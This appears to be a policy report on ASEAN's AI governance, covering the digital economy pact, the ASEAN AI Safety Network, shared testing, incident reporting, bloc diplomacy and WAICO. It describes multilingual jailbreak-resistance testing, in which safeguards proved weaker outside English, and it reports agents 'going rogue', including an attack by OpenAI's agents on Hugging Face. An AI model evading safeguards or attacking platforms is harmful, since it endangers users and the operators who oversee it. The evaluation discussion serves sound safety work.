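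DEFA is legally binding, but its AI provisions appear to require very little. JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency, gives the fullest description in *ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement Substantially Concluded* (2026). It wrote that the provisions on emerging technologies would set up cooperation and the sharing of best practice but "lack binding obligations". Most ASEAN members had no AI law of their own, so JETRO expected training and other capacity building instead of enforceable standards.

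JETRO based this on the position in November 2025, before negotiators had settled the final text, but later descriptions are similar. Allan Gepty, the Philippine trade official, spoke only of cooperation on AI in SunStar in September 2026. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia's *ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (2026) places AI among "emerging areas", separate from six core subjects such as digital payments and cross-border data flows. AI also isn't among the projects that Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, hopes to have ready in early 2027, which are payment systems, digital identities for businesses and electronic trade documents.

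On AI, DEFA seems to combine high obligation with low precision. Members have a legal duty to cooperate, but they could probably meet it by attending workshops. The Economic Research Institute for ASEAN and East Asia had hoped for more. In *Harnessing AI for ASEAN's Future*, it warned that only six members had explicit AI strategies, and it wanted AI commitments in DEFA to bring national policies closer together.

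The pact's protection of source code could have a more direct effect on AI oversight. Source code is the human-readable text of a program, and companies usually treat it as a trade secret. Mahusin and Priliadi (2025) explain in *Shaping Source Code Provision in DEFA* that trade agreements increasingly stop governments from demanding it as a condition of entering a market. That protects developers from theft by competitors, but a regulator investigating a loan model for discrimination might need to inspect the code. JETRO expected exceptions for national security, which governments could invoke without dispute. An investigation into unfair lending would be hard to justify on those grounds, so the regulator's access could depend on what other exceptions the final text allows.

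Before the signing, civil society groups complained that the negotiations had gone ahead without meaningful public consultation. Newswav's *NGOs call for greater transparency, public engagement on DEFA* reports that Bhima Yudhistira Adhinegara, who heads the Indonesian research centre CELIOS, argued that people needed to know what was in the agreement. Access to the text matters for the source-code provision, for example, because its effect depends on the exact wording of the exceptions.

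For AI governance, the pact's most useful feature may be its flexible timetable. Gan said countries ready for a particular project could start it while others joined later, which he described in CNA's *ASEAN countries sign world's first region-wide digital economy pact* as a way to avoid moving at the pace of the slowest member. The Asian Development Bank will pledge up to US$5 billion by 2030 to help implement the pact, according to The Business Times' *Asean's economic agenda gets big push*. If some of that money trained AI regulators, even a weak clause on cooperation could have a noticeable effect.

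### What nobody has measured

There is no public count of the companies that have completed the ASEAN Guide's template, changed a product because of it or assigned someone to apply it, or of the ministries that use it when they buy AI or write rules. This is partly due to the Guide's design, under which companies keep their completed forms and ASEAN does not ask how many exist.

In February 2026 the ASEAN Foundation released research on AI readiness among students, educators and parents in ten member states, summarised in Vietnam Investment Review's *ASEAN unveils digital outlook, AI readiness research* (2026). In Vietnam, almost 90% of students and about 82% of educators reported using generative AI, but only about a quarter of the students had received formal training, compared with nearly two-thirds of the educators. These figures don't measure whether hospitals or banks test their models.

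The OECD's four stages are similarly limited to tracking what governments have written, so Malaysia would stay in the top group even if no Malaysian company had read the national guidelines.

The ASEAN Banking Council could easily measure uptake by asking its members' banks whether they have used the template and what they changed afterwards. Asking before the common baseline comes out and again two years later would give the region its first real evidence of whether voluntary AI guidance affects companies. Even a low figure would be useful, because it could show whether firms found the template too expensive or too vague, or had never heard of it.

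### Consolidation, fragmentation or a mixture

The Lowy Institute sees three possible futures for ASEAN's approach. In the first, consolidation, the voluntary principles mature into common norms. In the second, fragmentation, member states align with the EU, the United States or China. In the third, hybridisation, ASEAN's framework mixes with outside approaches.

National policies so far fit hybridisation best. Brunei follows ASEAN, Malaysia refers to the OECD, Singapore has linked its toolkit to an American framework, and Vietnam has combined European-style risk classes with its own concern for sovereignty. Outside influence can also come through technical cooperation. According to the OECD, Laos is working with China on its first large-scale AI system while it drafts its AI strategy.

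But hybridisation is also the easiest of the three to confirm, because almost any region will show some mixture. A company that has followed the ASEAN Guide in one country would care more about how much work remains in the next. In Brunei, there would probably not be much. In Vietnam, the company would still have to meet all its statutory duties, and the completed template would at best supply some of the evidence.

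That gap could widen. If Thailand passes a law with risk categories that differ from Vietnam's, a company could face two sets of legal duties for the same product, and the Guide would not resolve the differences. Regulation would then be fragmented in practice, even if both governments still endorsed every ASEAN principle. If supervisors in several countries accepted the banking baseline, however, requirements for banks would be partly consolidated before those for the rest of the economy.

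### The dispute over binding regional rules

Soon after the Guide appeared, Ngo Di Lan, a researcher at the Diplomatic Academy of Vietnam, responded to it in Fulcrum's *Beyond the Guide*. He welcomed it as a first step but called for talks on a binding treaty or code of conduct for high-risk AI. His main concern was military AI, especially weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. He also wanted the agreement to address biased algorithms and the use of frontier models in critical decisions.

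Ngo accepted that a binding text would be much harder to agree on than voluntary guidance, but he thought one was necessary to prevent misuse and reduce existential risks. His argument is strongest where one country's choices endanger another. A bank that ignores the Guide mostly harms its own customers, whose government can step in, but an army that deploys an unreliable autonomous weapon near a disputed border endangers neighbouring countries that have no authority over it.

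The usual reply is that the members' capacities are too unequal, which is partly why Fong thinks a more ambitious instrument "would miss the mark". According to the OECD, Singapore has 3.5 AI professionals per 1,000 workers, Malaysia has 0.5, and Indonesia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam have about 0.2 each. Outside Singapore, regulators would struggle to hire anyone who could audit a complex model.

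Vietnam's experience weakens this reply. The country has only about 0.2 AI professionals per 1,000 workers, yet it has passed a comprehensive AI law. A shortage of experts evidently doesn't stop a government from legislating, though it may stop it from enforcing the law well. Treaties can also allow for unequal capacity. JETRO expected ASEAN's less developed members to need five to ten years to put DEFA into practice, and ASEAN still concluded it as a binding agreement.

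A binding rule that required testing frontier models for dangerous abilities would depend on scarce expertise and on access that foreign developers may refuse. Schwab and colleagues found that, of the twenty jurisdictions they studied, only the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. An ASEAN treaty that began with frontier testing would therefore attempt something that some richer governments have not. Schwab and colleagues also discuss the researcher Anton Leicht's argument that states without frontier developers can achieve more by governing how people deploy AI.

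A duty to warn neighbours about serious AI incidents would be much easier to administer. Each government would need a contact point, and they would all need to agree on what counts as a serious incident. ASEAN already recommended developing such a definition in its 2025 supplement. Cambodia could pass on a report about a faulty medical model without employing anyone who could rebuild the model. The obstacle would be more political than technical, because governments would have to admit failures in their own hospitals or ministries, and any of the eleven member states could block the agreement.

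## Regional AI safety networks and shared testing

ASEAN governments already warn one another about cyber-attacks. All member states have joined an information-sharing platform run by the bloc's computer emergency response team, the ASEAN Regional CERT, according to Crowell & Moring's *ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting 2026* (2026). The ASEAN AI Safety Network (ASEAN AI Safe) could provide a similar channel for AI failures. The bloc's leaders agreed to create the network in October 2025, but it had not formally opened by July 2026.

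### How ASEAN AI Safe came about

The ASEAN AI Safety Network began as a Malaysian project. ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the idea in Bangkok in January 2025 and published the generative AI supplement at the same meeting. Malaysia's Ministry of Digital then led a feasibility study and consulted the other members, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network* (2025). MyDIGITAL, a Malaysian agency, hosts the centre responsible for the study. The centre belongs to a group of technology policy centres linked to the World Economic Forum.

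Malaysians had several reasons to want a regional AI safety body. Khazanah Research Institute's *Malaysia's role in AI safety in Southeast Asia* argued that larger powers were neglecting safety in a race for technological supremacy. It noted that the February 2025 AI summit in Paris had turned from safety to inclusion and sustainability, and that the EU had dropped a planned directive on AI liability. It concluded that Southeast Asian countries needed to cooperate on safety themselves.

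Adrian Marcellus, who heads the centre behind the feasibility study, also wanted the members to gain a "better voice on the global stage", as Gonzalez reports in *The ASEAN AI Safety Network to advance AI safety for the region*. Malaysia, which chaired ASEAN in 2025, listed the network among the economic achievements it hoped to deliver that year. Conferences and training courses would serve these diplomatic and economic aims about as well as a testing laboratory and cost much less, so the founders have some reason to settle for a network that never tests a model.

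ASEAN leaders adopted the declaration in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. Its opening lines reaffirm an interest in unlocking AI's potential "while mitigating its associated risks" (ASEAN, 2025).

### What the leaders agreed

The ASEAN AI Safety Network is voluntary and non-binding. According to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, its functions are to share knowledge, coordinate research, encourage cooperation between disciplines, and help countries develop safeguards. CADE, a project that supports civil society groups in digital policy, mentions misinformation, fraud, cross-border harm and uneven technical capacity as ASEAN leaders' concerns. These concerns fit ASEAN's broad use of "safety".

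The declaration creates an institution but gives it little authority. The functions CADE describes would not let the network decide whether a bank had followed the ASEAN Guide, order a company to hand over a model, or overrule a national regulator.

ASEAN AI Safe supports two existing bodies, the digital ministries' senior officials and the Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI). The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) describes a plan in which a dedicated secretariat in Malaysia would run the network and a Governing Council of senior ASEAN officials would set its direction. The WG-AI would remain ASEAN's main contact on AI for companies and other outsiders.

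If the WG-AI wanted guidance on testing customer-service chatbots in Thai, it could ask the network to find researchers who had already done such tests, compare their methods and draft a recommendation. The officials would then decide by consensus, as is usual in ASEAN, whether to adopt it. This would keep technical work closely connected to policymaking, but it would also let a reluctant government try to weaken the draft before publication.

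Singapore leads the working group and Malaysia hosts the network, so the two countries would have to work together closely. A third body, ASEAN's science and technology committee, has led work on generative AI and partnerships with outside powers, according to *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025). Unless the three bodies divide the work clearly, a university with a new safety test might have to present it to all of them.

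CADE considers civil society an integral part of the network because the leaders' declaration names it as a partner alongside universities and industry. This may overstate civil society's role, which will depend more on the network's operating rules than on the declaration. If only officials sit on the Governing Council, a consumer group could attend workshops but have no way to put a dangerous product on the agenda.

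### Delays and missing details

In August 2025, ASEAN expected to begin rolling out its AI Safety Network by early 2026, according to The Sun's *ASEAN AI Safety Network to debut at October 2025 summit* (2025). ASEAN's leaders left ministers to settle the operating framework and lasting funding, and Malaysia was to bring the ministers a formal proposal. In December, the US-ASEAN Business Council still expected the headquarters to open in early 2026, once ministers had endorsed the proposal at their January meeting in Hanoi.

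After the meeting, Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, announced that the ministers had endorsed the leaders' declaration and that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur. His statement, as reported in The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026), gives no budget, staff numbers or opening date. The heads of government had adopted the declaration three months earlier, so the ministers' endorsement did little to get the office running.

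In July 2026, ASEAN Secretary-General Kao Kim Hourn said in *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (2026) that the network "will be formally established within this year". Philippine President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. mentioned progress on shared AI goals in his speech opening the leaders' summit in Manila that November. The Turkish broadcaster NTV's report on the speech, *ASEAN liderleri, bölgesel işbirliği ve güvenlik gündemiyle bir araya geldi* (2026), doesn't mention the network, so it is unclear whether ASEAN met its second deadline.

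A delay of less than a year is common for a new international office and doesn't mean the project has failed, but it does qualify the argument that soft law is fast. ASEAN went from endorsing the project to adopting a declaration in nine months. Opening an office also requires a lease, a payroll and an agreement on who pays for them, and leaving out legal obligations doesn't make these easier to arrange.

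Kao calls ASEAN AI Safe the world's first regionally endorsed AI safety network. Even if that is true, regional endorsement doesn't show what the network can do.

### Networks and testing institutes

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced models and researches their risks. A coordinating network brings together people who may or may not do this work. Their names are easily confused, but the two need very different resources.

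| | Coordinating network | AI safety institute |
|---|---|---|
| Main work | Meetings, training and shared guidance | Tests of models and research on risks |
| Staff | A small secretariat and outside experts | Its own engineers and specialists |
| Access to models | None needed for most tasks | Public access at least, and early access for some tests |
| Typical output | Guidelines, reports and contacts | Test methods, results and technical advice |
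| Main weakness | Depends on others for evidence | Expensive and short of specialists |

Suppose a Thai bank wants to know whether a chatbot will write convincing scam messages in Thai. An institute could test this by sending the chatbot several hundred requests and counting how often it complied. A network could find out that a university in Bangkok had already run this test and pass the results to banks in Vietnam, but it would have nothing to share if nobody had run the test.

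A network could become more like an institute, without owning a laboratory, by paying members' laboratories to run tests. MyDIGITAL includes research among the network's expected activities, so funding tests wouldn't conflict with the network's purpose. The network would need a budget that covers testing as well as meetings.

### Singapore's institute and its partners

In 2024, Singapore's government made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University the country's AI safety institute. The centre was already researching ways to make digital systems trustworthy. The institute studies safeguards and develops tests, while IMDA, the digital regulator, handles much of the policy. Unlike the EU's AI Office, the institute doesn't enforce an AI law.

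Chua and colleagues put the centre's funding at US$37 million, compared with €46.5 million for the EU's AI Office and a British plan to spend £100 million on AI safety research by 2030. These sums cover different periods and tasks, and Singapore's includes work other than testing advanced models, but they give an idea of the scale of a serious national effort. Chua and colleagues report that Thailand, the Philippines and Vietnam have taken at least initial steps towards government-backed safety research, but the region's other members have much less to build on.

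Singapore's institute also belongs to an international network that first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name leaves out "safety" but describes the shared work well, since much of it is checking whether different teams get comparable results when they test the same model.

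The international network is voluntary, like ASEAN AI Safe, but most of its members had testing teams or were building them. Singapore was the only ASEAN state among the founders. This gave Southeast Asia a link to the technical work, though Singapore had no mandate to represent Cambodia or Indonesia. In *AI safety needs Southeast Asia's expertise and engagement*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2025) argued that countries in the region were still excluded from critical AI governance discussions while developing safety methods suited to local conditions.

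### A joint test in ten languages

In one example of shared testing, Singapore led the international network's multilingual exercise, with participants from Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The exercise tested whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English also refuses it in other languages.

Their joint paper, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describes the exercise. The teams tested Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, and Google's Gemma 2, both open-weight models that anyone can download and run. The languages were Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some of these languages have far more text for training and testing models than others.

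The teams used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in five categories: privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. A second AI model judged the answers, and people who knew the languages also reviewed them. Using a model as a judge is quick and inexpensive, but the model may handle Telugu less well than English.

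The safeguards varied in effectiveness by language and type of harm, and they tended to be slightly weaker outside English. The AI judge's reliability also varied. The teams concluded that future tests need translations suited to local culture, more thorough checks of the judge's instructions, and clearer rules for human reviewers.

Errors by the AI judge can distort comparisons between languages. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests in English and the same 100 in Malay, and the judge rates 95 of the English answers as safe but only 90 of the Malay ones. Malay speakers then find that four of the rejected answers were harmless, so the true Malay figure is 94 and the gap shrinks from five answers to one. The judge could also make the opposite mistake and miss dangerous advice in slang. Without human reviewers, testers could not tell whether a result reflected a weakness in the model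 or in the test.

The exercise provides only limited evidence about safety in Southeast Asia. Malay was the only language on the list that originated in the region, which leaves out Thai, Vietnamese, Khmer, Lao and Burmese, among others. The two models were not the most capable of their time, and the results may not apply to newer ones. Testing whether a model refuses harmful requests also doesn't measure whether it has the knowledge to help build a weapon, or whether people could lose control of it.

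The exercise was valuable mainly for what it showed about the testing method. The participating institutes found problems with translation and scoring while testing models that anyone could download. It would have been much worse to find the same problems in a confidential test of a new model shortly before its release. The members later tested AI agents in an exercise that covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity.

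### Testing in the region's languages

ASEAN AI Safe could extend the multilingual exercise to the languages it left out. Singapore's engineers can run the software, but people in Cambodia are better able to judge whether a reply in Khmer is polite, insulting or dangerous. Language testing is therefore one of the few areas of AI safety where the region's less wealthy members have expertise that the leading institutes lack.

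The cost of human review is modest. The exercise averaged about 600 prompts per language, so testing two models produces 1,200 answers per language. If two reviewers each spend five minutes on every answer, the review takes 200 hours. Translating the prompts at ten minutes each adds 100 hours. On these assumptions, ten more languages would take about 3,000 hours, or less than a year's work for two full-time staff. Engineers, computing and quality checks would add to the cost, but the total would still be small compared with a national institute's budget.

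Good test prompts are harder to obtain than labor. An English request to write a fake tax-refund message might translate perfectly into Khmer and still describe a fraud that nobody in Cambodia would fall for. Local police, banks and consumer groups could supply better examples. Testers should also include harmless questions, because a model that refused every request in Burmese would pass a test made up only of harmful requests but be useless to people in Myanmar.

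Developers would need to see enough of the results to fix problems, but the network shouldn't publish every test prompt. Once prompts are online, they can end up in the training data of later models, which may then score well on the test without being any safer in general. The secretariat could publish sample prompts and keep the rest private for future tests.

Chua and colleagues propose a broader division of labour called "lead-and-leverage". Countries with more research capacity, such as Singapore, Thailand and the Philippines, would lead on safety research and share their findings. The others would adopt proven methods without paying the full cost of developing them. This makes sense for software, since ten countries can share a testing tool instead of each writing their own.

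Judgment is harder to share than testing tools. A ministry that has never tested a model may not know whether a result from Singapore applies to a hospital in Laos. Countries that rely on others' tests also need to share their knowledge of local languages and harms with the testers. The proposal would be stronger if every member that used the shared tools also contributed reviewers, prompts or reports of failures.

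The network could build on existing work. AI Forum Cambodia, a non-governmental organisation, agreed in 2025 to develop an open Khmer language model with AI Singapore, a national research programme. They could also use the text they collect for the model to help write safety tests, as long as they kept the test material out of the training data. Singapore's AI Verify and Moonshot toolkits could supply some of the testing software.

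### Sharing reports of AI failures

The regional cyber platform offers a template for sharing incident reports. Suppose a hospital in Manila discovers that, after an update, its AI model for reading chest scans has begun to miss tuberculosis in older patients. The hospital tells a national contact point, which removes any patient data and sends the secretariat the product's name and version number and a description of the fault. The secretariat alerts the other ten members. A hospital in Jakarta can then check its own copy of the model the same day, without waiting for patients to be harmed.

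Such a report is useful only if its format requires specific details. The system's version number and the affected age group would help the hospital in Jakarta, but "An AI system gave incorrect medical results" wouldn't. The vendor should be able to correct mistakes in the report, but not to delay an urgent warning.

Copying the cyber platform would not be enough, because a hospital that reports a faulty AI model may have to admit its own mistake, whereas a company that reports a cyber-attack is usually a victim. Governments could make reporting easier by keeping hospitals' names confidential and by sharing near misses as well as injuries.

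Data protection is another obstacle. Chua and colleagues describe poor cybersecurity as a common problem in the region, and found in mid-2025 that Myanmar and Timor-Leste had no consolidated data protection laws. A central database of detailed medical or financial incidents would be an attractive target for hackers. The network could avoid much of this risk by collecting only what other users of a product need to know.

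Incident reports also have an advantage over tests because they show how models fail in real use. A laboratory might never think to test a model on a scan from an old machine in a rural clinic. If several countries reported the same fault, the network could write a test for it and ask the developer to run that test before the next update.

### Staff, access to models and money

The network could run language tests and handle incident reports with a small team. It would need engineers to maintain the tests, a statistician or someone with similar training, a person to handle reports, and paid reviewers in each country. Members could lend staff for a year or two so that the secretariat needs fewer permanent hires, but those with the fewest specialists would find it hardest to spare any. Chua and colleagues attribute the shortage of specialists to low wages and a lack of training routes, and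 a few temporary posts in Kuala Lumpur won't fix either.

The access the network needs depends on the model and the test. Anyone with enough computing power can download an open-weight model and examine it in detail. For closed models, the network could pay for the same access as any customer, which is enough to test whether a public chatbot refuses harmful requests in Thai. The network would need the developer's cooperation to measure what the underlying model could do without its safeguards, or to find a dangerous ability before release.

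ASEAN would have some bargaining power if its members asked for access together, since the region has more than 700 million people. A developer might allow early language tests because they would improve its product in a large market. It would have less reason to share an unreleased model for tests of biological or cyber risks, especially if the network lacked secure computers and staff qualified to interpret the results. For these risks, the network could more realistically get findings from Singapore's institute and its international partners, where confidentiality agreements allow.

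The biggest practical question is still how to meet the leaders' call for a lasting source of funding. Malaysia's offer to host the secretariat doesn't settle who would pay for tests in Lao or reviewers in Dili. Outside partners are one possible source. In an agreement published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, ASEAN and Japan name both the WG-AI and the network as channels for cooperation on AI safety.

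Outside funding can be withdrawn. Chua and colleagues warn that cuts to USAID, which helped fund ASEAN's Responsible AI Roadmap, have left later digital projects in doubt. A network that relied on one foreign donor could lose its staff after an election in the donor's country. Small regular contributions from all members, with larger ones from the richest, would let the secretariat keep incident reporting going while it sought grants for particular tests.

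### A separate body for catastrophic risks

Chua and colleagues want ASEAN to go further and set up a taskforce on frontier AI and catastrophic risks, called SAFER. Its staff would watch for dangerous developments, run emergency exercises and help members agree on common positions abroad. They drew on six roundtables with more than 30 panellists, held between September 2024 and March 2025, and on additional research. Brookings published their analysis with AI Safety Asia, a non-profit that campaigns for more work on AI safety in the region and so could be expected to support a new safety body.

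Their priorities are more cautious than the proposal might suggest. They consider it urgent and important to prepare for frontier AI, train specialists and bring every country up to a basic standard of governance. They consider strategies for catastrophic risk important but less urgent, because many governments still lack basic capacity and experts haven't settled how to manage such risks. A regional taskforce would let national ministries concentrate on more immediate problems.

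The two priorities are hard to separate in practice, because better agents and stronger cyber abilities are frontier developments that can also contribute to a catastrophe. ASEAN's generative AI supplement at least raises self-improving agents and loss of control for future consideration, so Chua and colleagues overstate the gap in ASEAN's work when they write that it hasn't considered agents or artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of tasks).

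A regional taskforce also couldn't take over governments' most difficult duties. It could warn that a new model made attacks on power grids easier, but each country would still have to secure its own grid and decide when to disconnect a system. If ministries stopped working on the problem because a regional body was handling it, nobody in their countries would be ready to act on the warning.

Chua and colleagues recognise that a new body could waste effort, so they suggest attaching SAFER to the WG-AI or having it report to the digital ministers and their senior officials. After a review, it would close or merge into the WG-AI unless members agreed by consensus to renew it. They propose paying for it from existing Japanese and European funds for ASEAN. Two months after their report appeared, the leaders adopted the declaration on ASEAN AI Safe. A second new organisation now looks harder to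 justify while the first is still getting started.

A small unit inside the network could do the most useful part of SAFER's work. Its staff could read the test results that institutes publish, explain which ones matter to Southeast Asian hospitals, banks and power companies, and organise one emergency exercise a year. In an exercise, governments might be told that a widely used AI agent is copying customer records across borders, and each would have to say whom it would call and which systems it could switch off. Even governments with no AI researchers could take part, and they could fix problems such as missing phone numbers before a real attack.

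## How groups of states coordinate positions in AI safety debates

ASEAN's digital ministers hope that working together on AI safety will also give the region more influence abroad. On 16 January 2026 they adopted the *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration*, agreeing to strengthen the region's "collective voice in global AI governance". The phrase comes at the end of a long item that also covers policy harmonisation, AI infrastructure and sandboxes. The ministers put the WG-AI in charge of the work, with support from ASEAN AI Safe, but didn't specify what positions the region should promote.

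Even governments that broadly agree need several steps to form a common position. Officials settle the wording at home, and ministers or leaders issue it as a joint statement. A representative then presents the statement abroad, and the member states vote or sign in line with it.

### From a draft to a vote

If ASEAN wanted frontier AI developers to warn every affected country within 72 hours of a serious incident, the WG-AI would draft the request and each government would look for problems. Vietnam might insist that warnings go through a national authority, Laos might ask who would pay for its contact point, and Singapore might want to include near misses. Since all eleven members have to agree, the final text might only ask developers to share information promptly and in line with national law, so a developer that waited three weeks could claim to have complied.

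Officials can save time by reusing wording that members have already accepted. For example, ASEAN's 2025 supplement on generative AI recommends a common understanding of AI incidents, and a negotiator could copy that passage into a statement for the UN without renegotiating it. Voluntary guides can therefore be useful in diplomacy whether or not companies follow them. But ASEAN wrote the guides for companies and policymakers in the region, so they contain few ready-made requests to foreign developers or their governments.

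Once ministers or leaders endorse the text, ASEAN's Secretary-General or the country holding its rotating chair (the Philippines in 2026) normally presents it. The ASEAN Charter requires members to coordinate and try to develop common positions in external relations. It also allows the Secretary-General to present ASEAN's views only within the policies and mandates that members have approved.

ASEAN Secretary-General Kao kept to the members' common positions in a speech in Shanghai on 18 July 2026. Two days earlier, 29 countries had signed an agreement there to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a Chinese initiative. Kao praised China for hosting the conference and proposed closer ASEAN-China coordination on standards, capacity-building, and norms for data and safety, but he didn't mention WAICO. Six of ASEAN's eleven members had not signed the agreement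 by then, so endorsing it would have gone beyond any common position.

ASEAN has the least control over the last step, when governments vote or sign declarations. The bloc has no vote of its own at the UN, and its members hold eleven of the 193 votes in the General Assembly, or less than 6%. Even if they all voted the same way, they could change the result only when the vote was close. Each government also decides for itself whether to sign a declaration.

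ASEAN has only partly completed the early steps. Neither the Hanoi declaration nor Kao's speech contains a specific request to frontier developers or the governments that oversee them. According to Kao, the AI declaration planned for the leaders' summit in November was about helping small businesses grow. That focus suits the region's economy, but it wouldn't give a Philippine diplomat a position on testing frontier models.

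### What the blocs want

In Shanghai, Kao asked for every country to have an equal opportunity to develop AI and benefit from it. He also wanted a "broader coalition", not only the largest powers, to shape AI governance. On safety, he said there was a consensus, despite differing national interests, that AI must not surpass or replace humans. His requests on capacity and representation were clearer than this safety principle, which does not specify what a developer should do when a model surpasses people at a particular task.

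The African Union, whose strategy is mostly about building capacity, divides the work more clearly, with the AU Commission leading in global debates. But on military AI, the AU's most developed safety concern, the Commission had still not finished its common African position in April 2026. Until it does, a delegate from Kenya or Senegal who speaks about autonomous weapons has no agreed continental text to rely on.

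The G77 is a negotiating group of more than 130 developing countries at the UN, including every ASEAN member and nearly all of Africa. Its chair country speaks for the group. Its usual priorities are development, finance and access to technology. Pakistan, a G77 member, expressed similar priorities when it joined WAICO. It backed cooperation across the Global South and efforts to close the AI divide, according to Geo News' *Pakistan joins global AI cooperation body as founding member* (2026).

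The G77 has roughly two-thirds of the votes in the General Assembly, so ASEAN's members could gain far more by getting their wording into the G77's position than by voting as a bloc of eleven. They would also have to compromise with more than a hundred other governments. Singapore tests advanced models, while some other G77 members have no national AI strategy. All of them can easily support a request for training, but a threshold for dangerous capabilities would require many of them to take a position on something they cannot measure.

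BRICS is smaller and includes China, which has frontier developers. Indonesia is the only ASEAN state with full membership. In Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, BRICS leaders issued a separate statement on AI governance that put the UN at the centre and called for fair access for developing countries. The members' interests differ particularly on safety rules, because a duty to test frontier models would fall directly on Chinese companies and hardly at all on Ethiopian ones.

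#### New Delhi and Geneva

At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, governments individually endorsed a voluntary declaration, so a bloc could influence the text mainly through what its members said in the negotiations. India already favoured the link between safety and capacity that many developing countries want, as its IT minister's foreword to the *International AI Safety Report* had shown. Such a link in a summit text is therefore weak evidence that the AU or the G77 put it there.

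The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025 to discuss non-military AI, which left the AU's main safety concern outside its scope. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. Representation was less of an issue than at a summit because every UN member could attend. However, small delegations can lack the staff to follow technical talks, so requests for capacity support still matter there.

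According to Kao, the Dialogue closed with the message that its success would depend on the principles adopted and on "concrete actions" before governments met again the following year. ASEAN, the AU, the G77 and BRICS could all support that message without changing their positions, so it isn't evidence of whose requests prevailed. It does give ASEAN a goal for the 2027 meeting, where a working channel for incident reports would be more persuasive than another statement about the region's voice.

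### WAICO and the split in ASEAN

China had proposed WAICO at the previous year's World AI Conference. According to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the founding agreement describes an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai, that will promote cooperation and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), President Xi Jinping presents WAICO as China's answer to the call of the Global South.

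The first signatories of the WAICO agreement included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. The Business Times' commentary *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* notes that no G7 or EU country joined, and argues that WAICO could shape how countries use AI without formal authority over them. This is plausible for a body that offers training and technology, because a ministry that learns to use one country's systems may later find it easier to buy from that country and follow its standards.

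Five ASEAN states signed at the launch: Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia and Myanmar, according to The Business Times' *What the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization means for businesses*. China's Foreign Ministry confirms Indonesia and Laos by name. Brunei and Vietnam followed on 31 July, according to the ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026), bringing the total to seven of ASEAN's eleven members.

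Eight more countries signed the WAICO agreement on 30 and 31 July, bringing the total to 37. In November, *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (Mchunu, 2026) reported on a Chinese Foreign Ministry briefing that put the number at 38 and announced China's ratification. Signing and ratifying are usually separate steps, so a signature doesn't show that a government has completed its domestic procedures. The Russian business site Klerk.ru gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect.

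WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, gave members a place to raise subjects that the Geneva Dialogue excludes. Iran's delegates called for affordable access to computing power and AI models, criticised restrictions on technology, and urged countries to counter military uses of AI. They also proposed a department for AI ethics. In Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*, an Iranian official says that some members received the idea well, but he was describing his own government's proposal, and their approval doesn't mean the department will get a budget or staff.

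The requests for access resemble those of the AU and G77, but WAICO's host, China, has advanced models and computing power to offer. At WAICO, a developing country can ask China directly for help with capacity instead of asking the UN and waiting for other governments to fund it. In exchange, China gains a leading role in an organisation that may later write standards.

### The Finnish-Norwegian declaration

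Singapore did not join WAICO at its launch, but in September it joined an initiative on frontier AI that Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre had started. Leaders issued its declaration on 21 September, during the UN General Assembly. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that the leaders cited warnings by scientists and executives, and recent cases in which AI systems had "gone rogue". Those cases included the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

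The declaration asks companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks. It asks governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure countries in all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. It asks UN members to build on existing mechanisms and explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

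Verification is the most ambitious of these ideas, because an outside body would need access to a developer's new model, or at least to the test records, to check a claim that it had passed every test. Convening states when a threshold is crossed is easier, since it only requires someone to alert governments and the governments to attend. They would first have to agree, though, on what counts as crossing the threshold.

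Reports differ on how strong the declaration is. The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust* describes it as a call for "binding" government oversight to replace corporate self-regulation. CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* reports that it asks states only to "explore" creating an institution. The request for mandatory testing points towards binding rules, because a company can't make a test mandatory for its competitors. But the declaration itself isn't binding, and a signatory that never passes a testing law would face political embarrassment at most.

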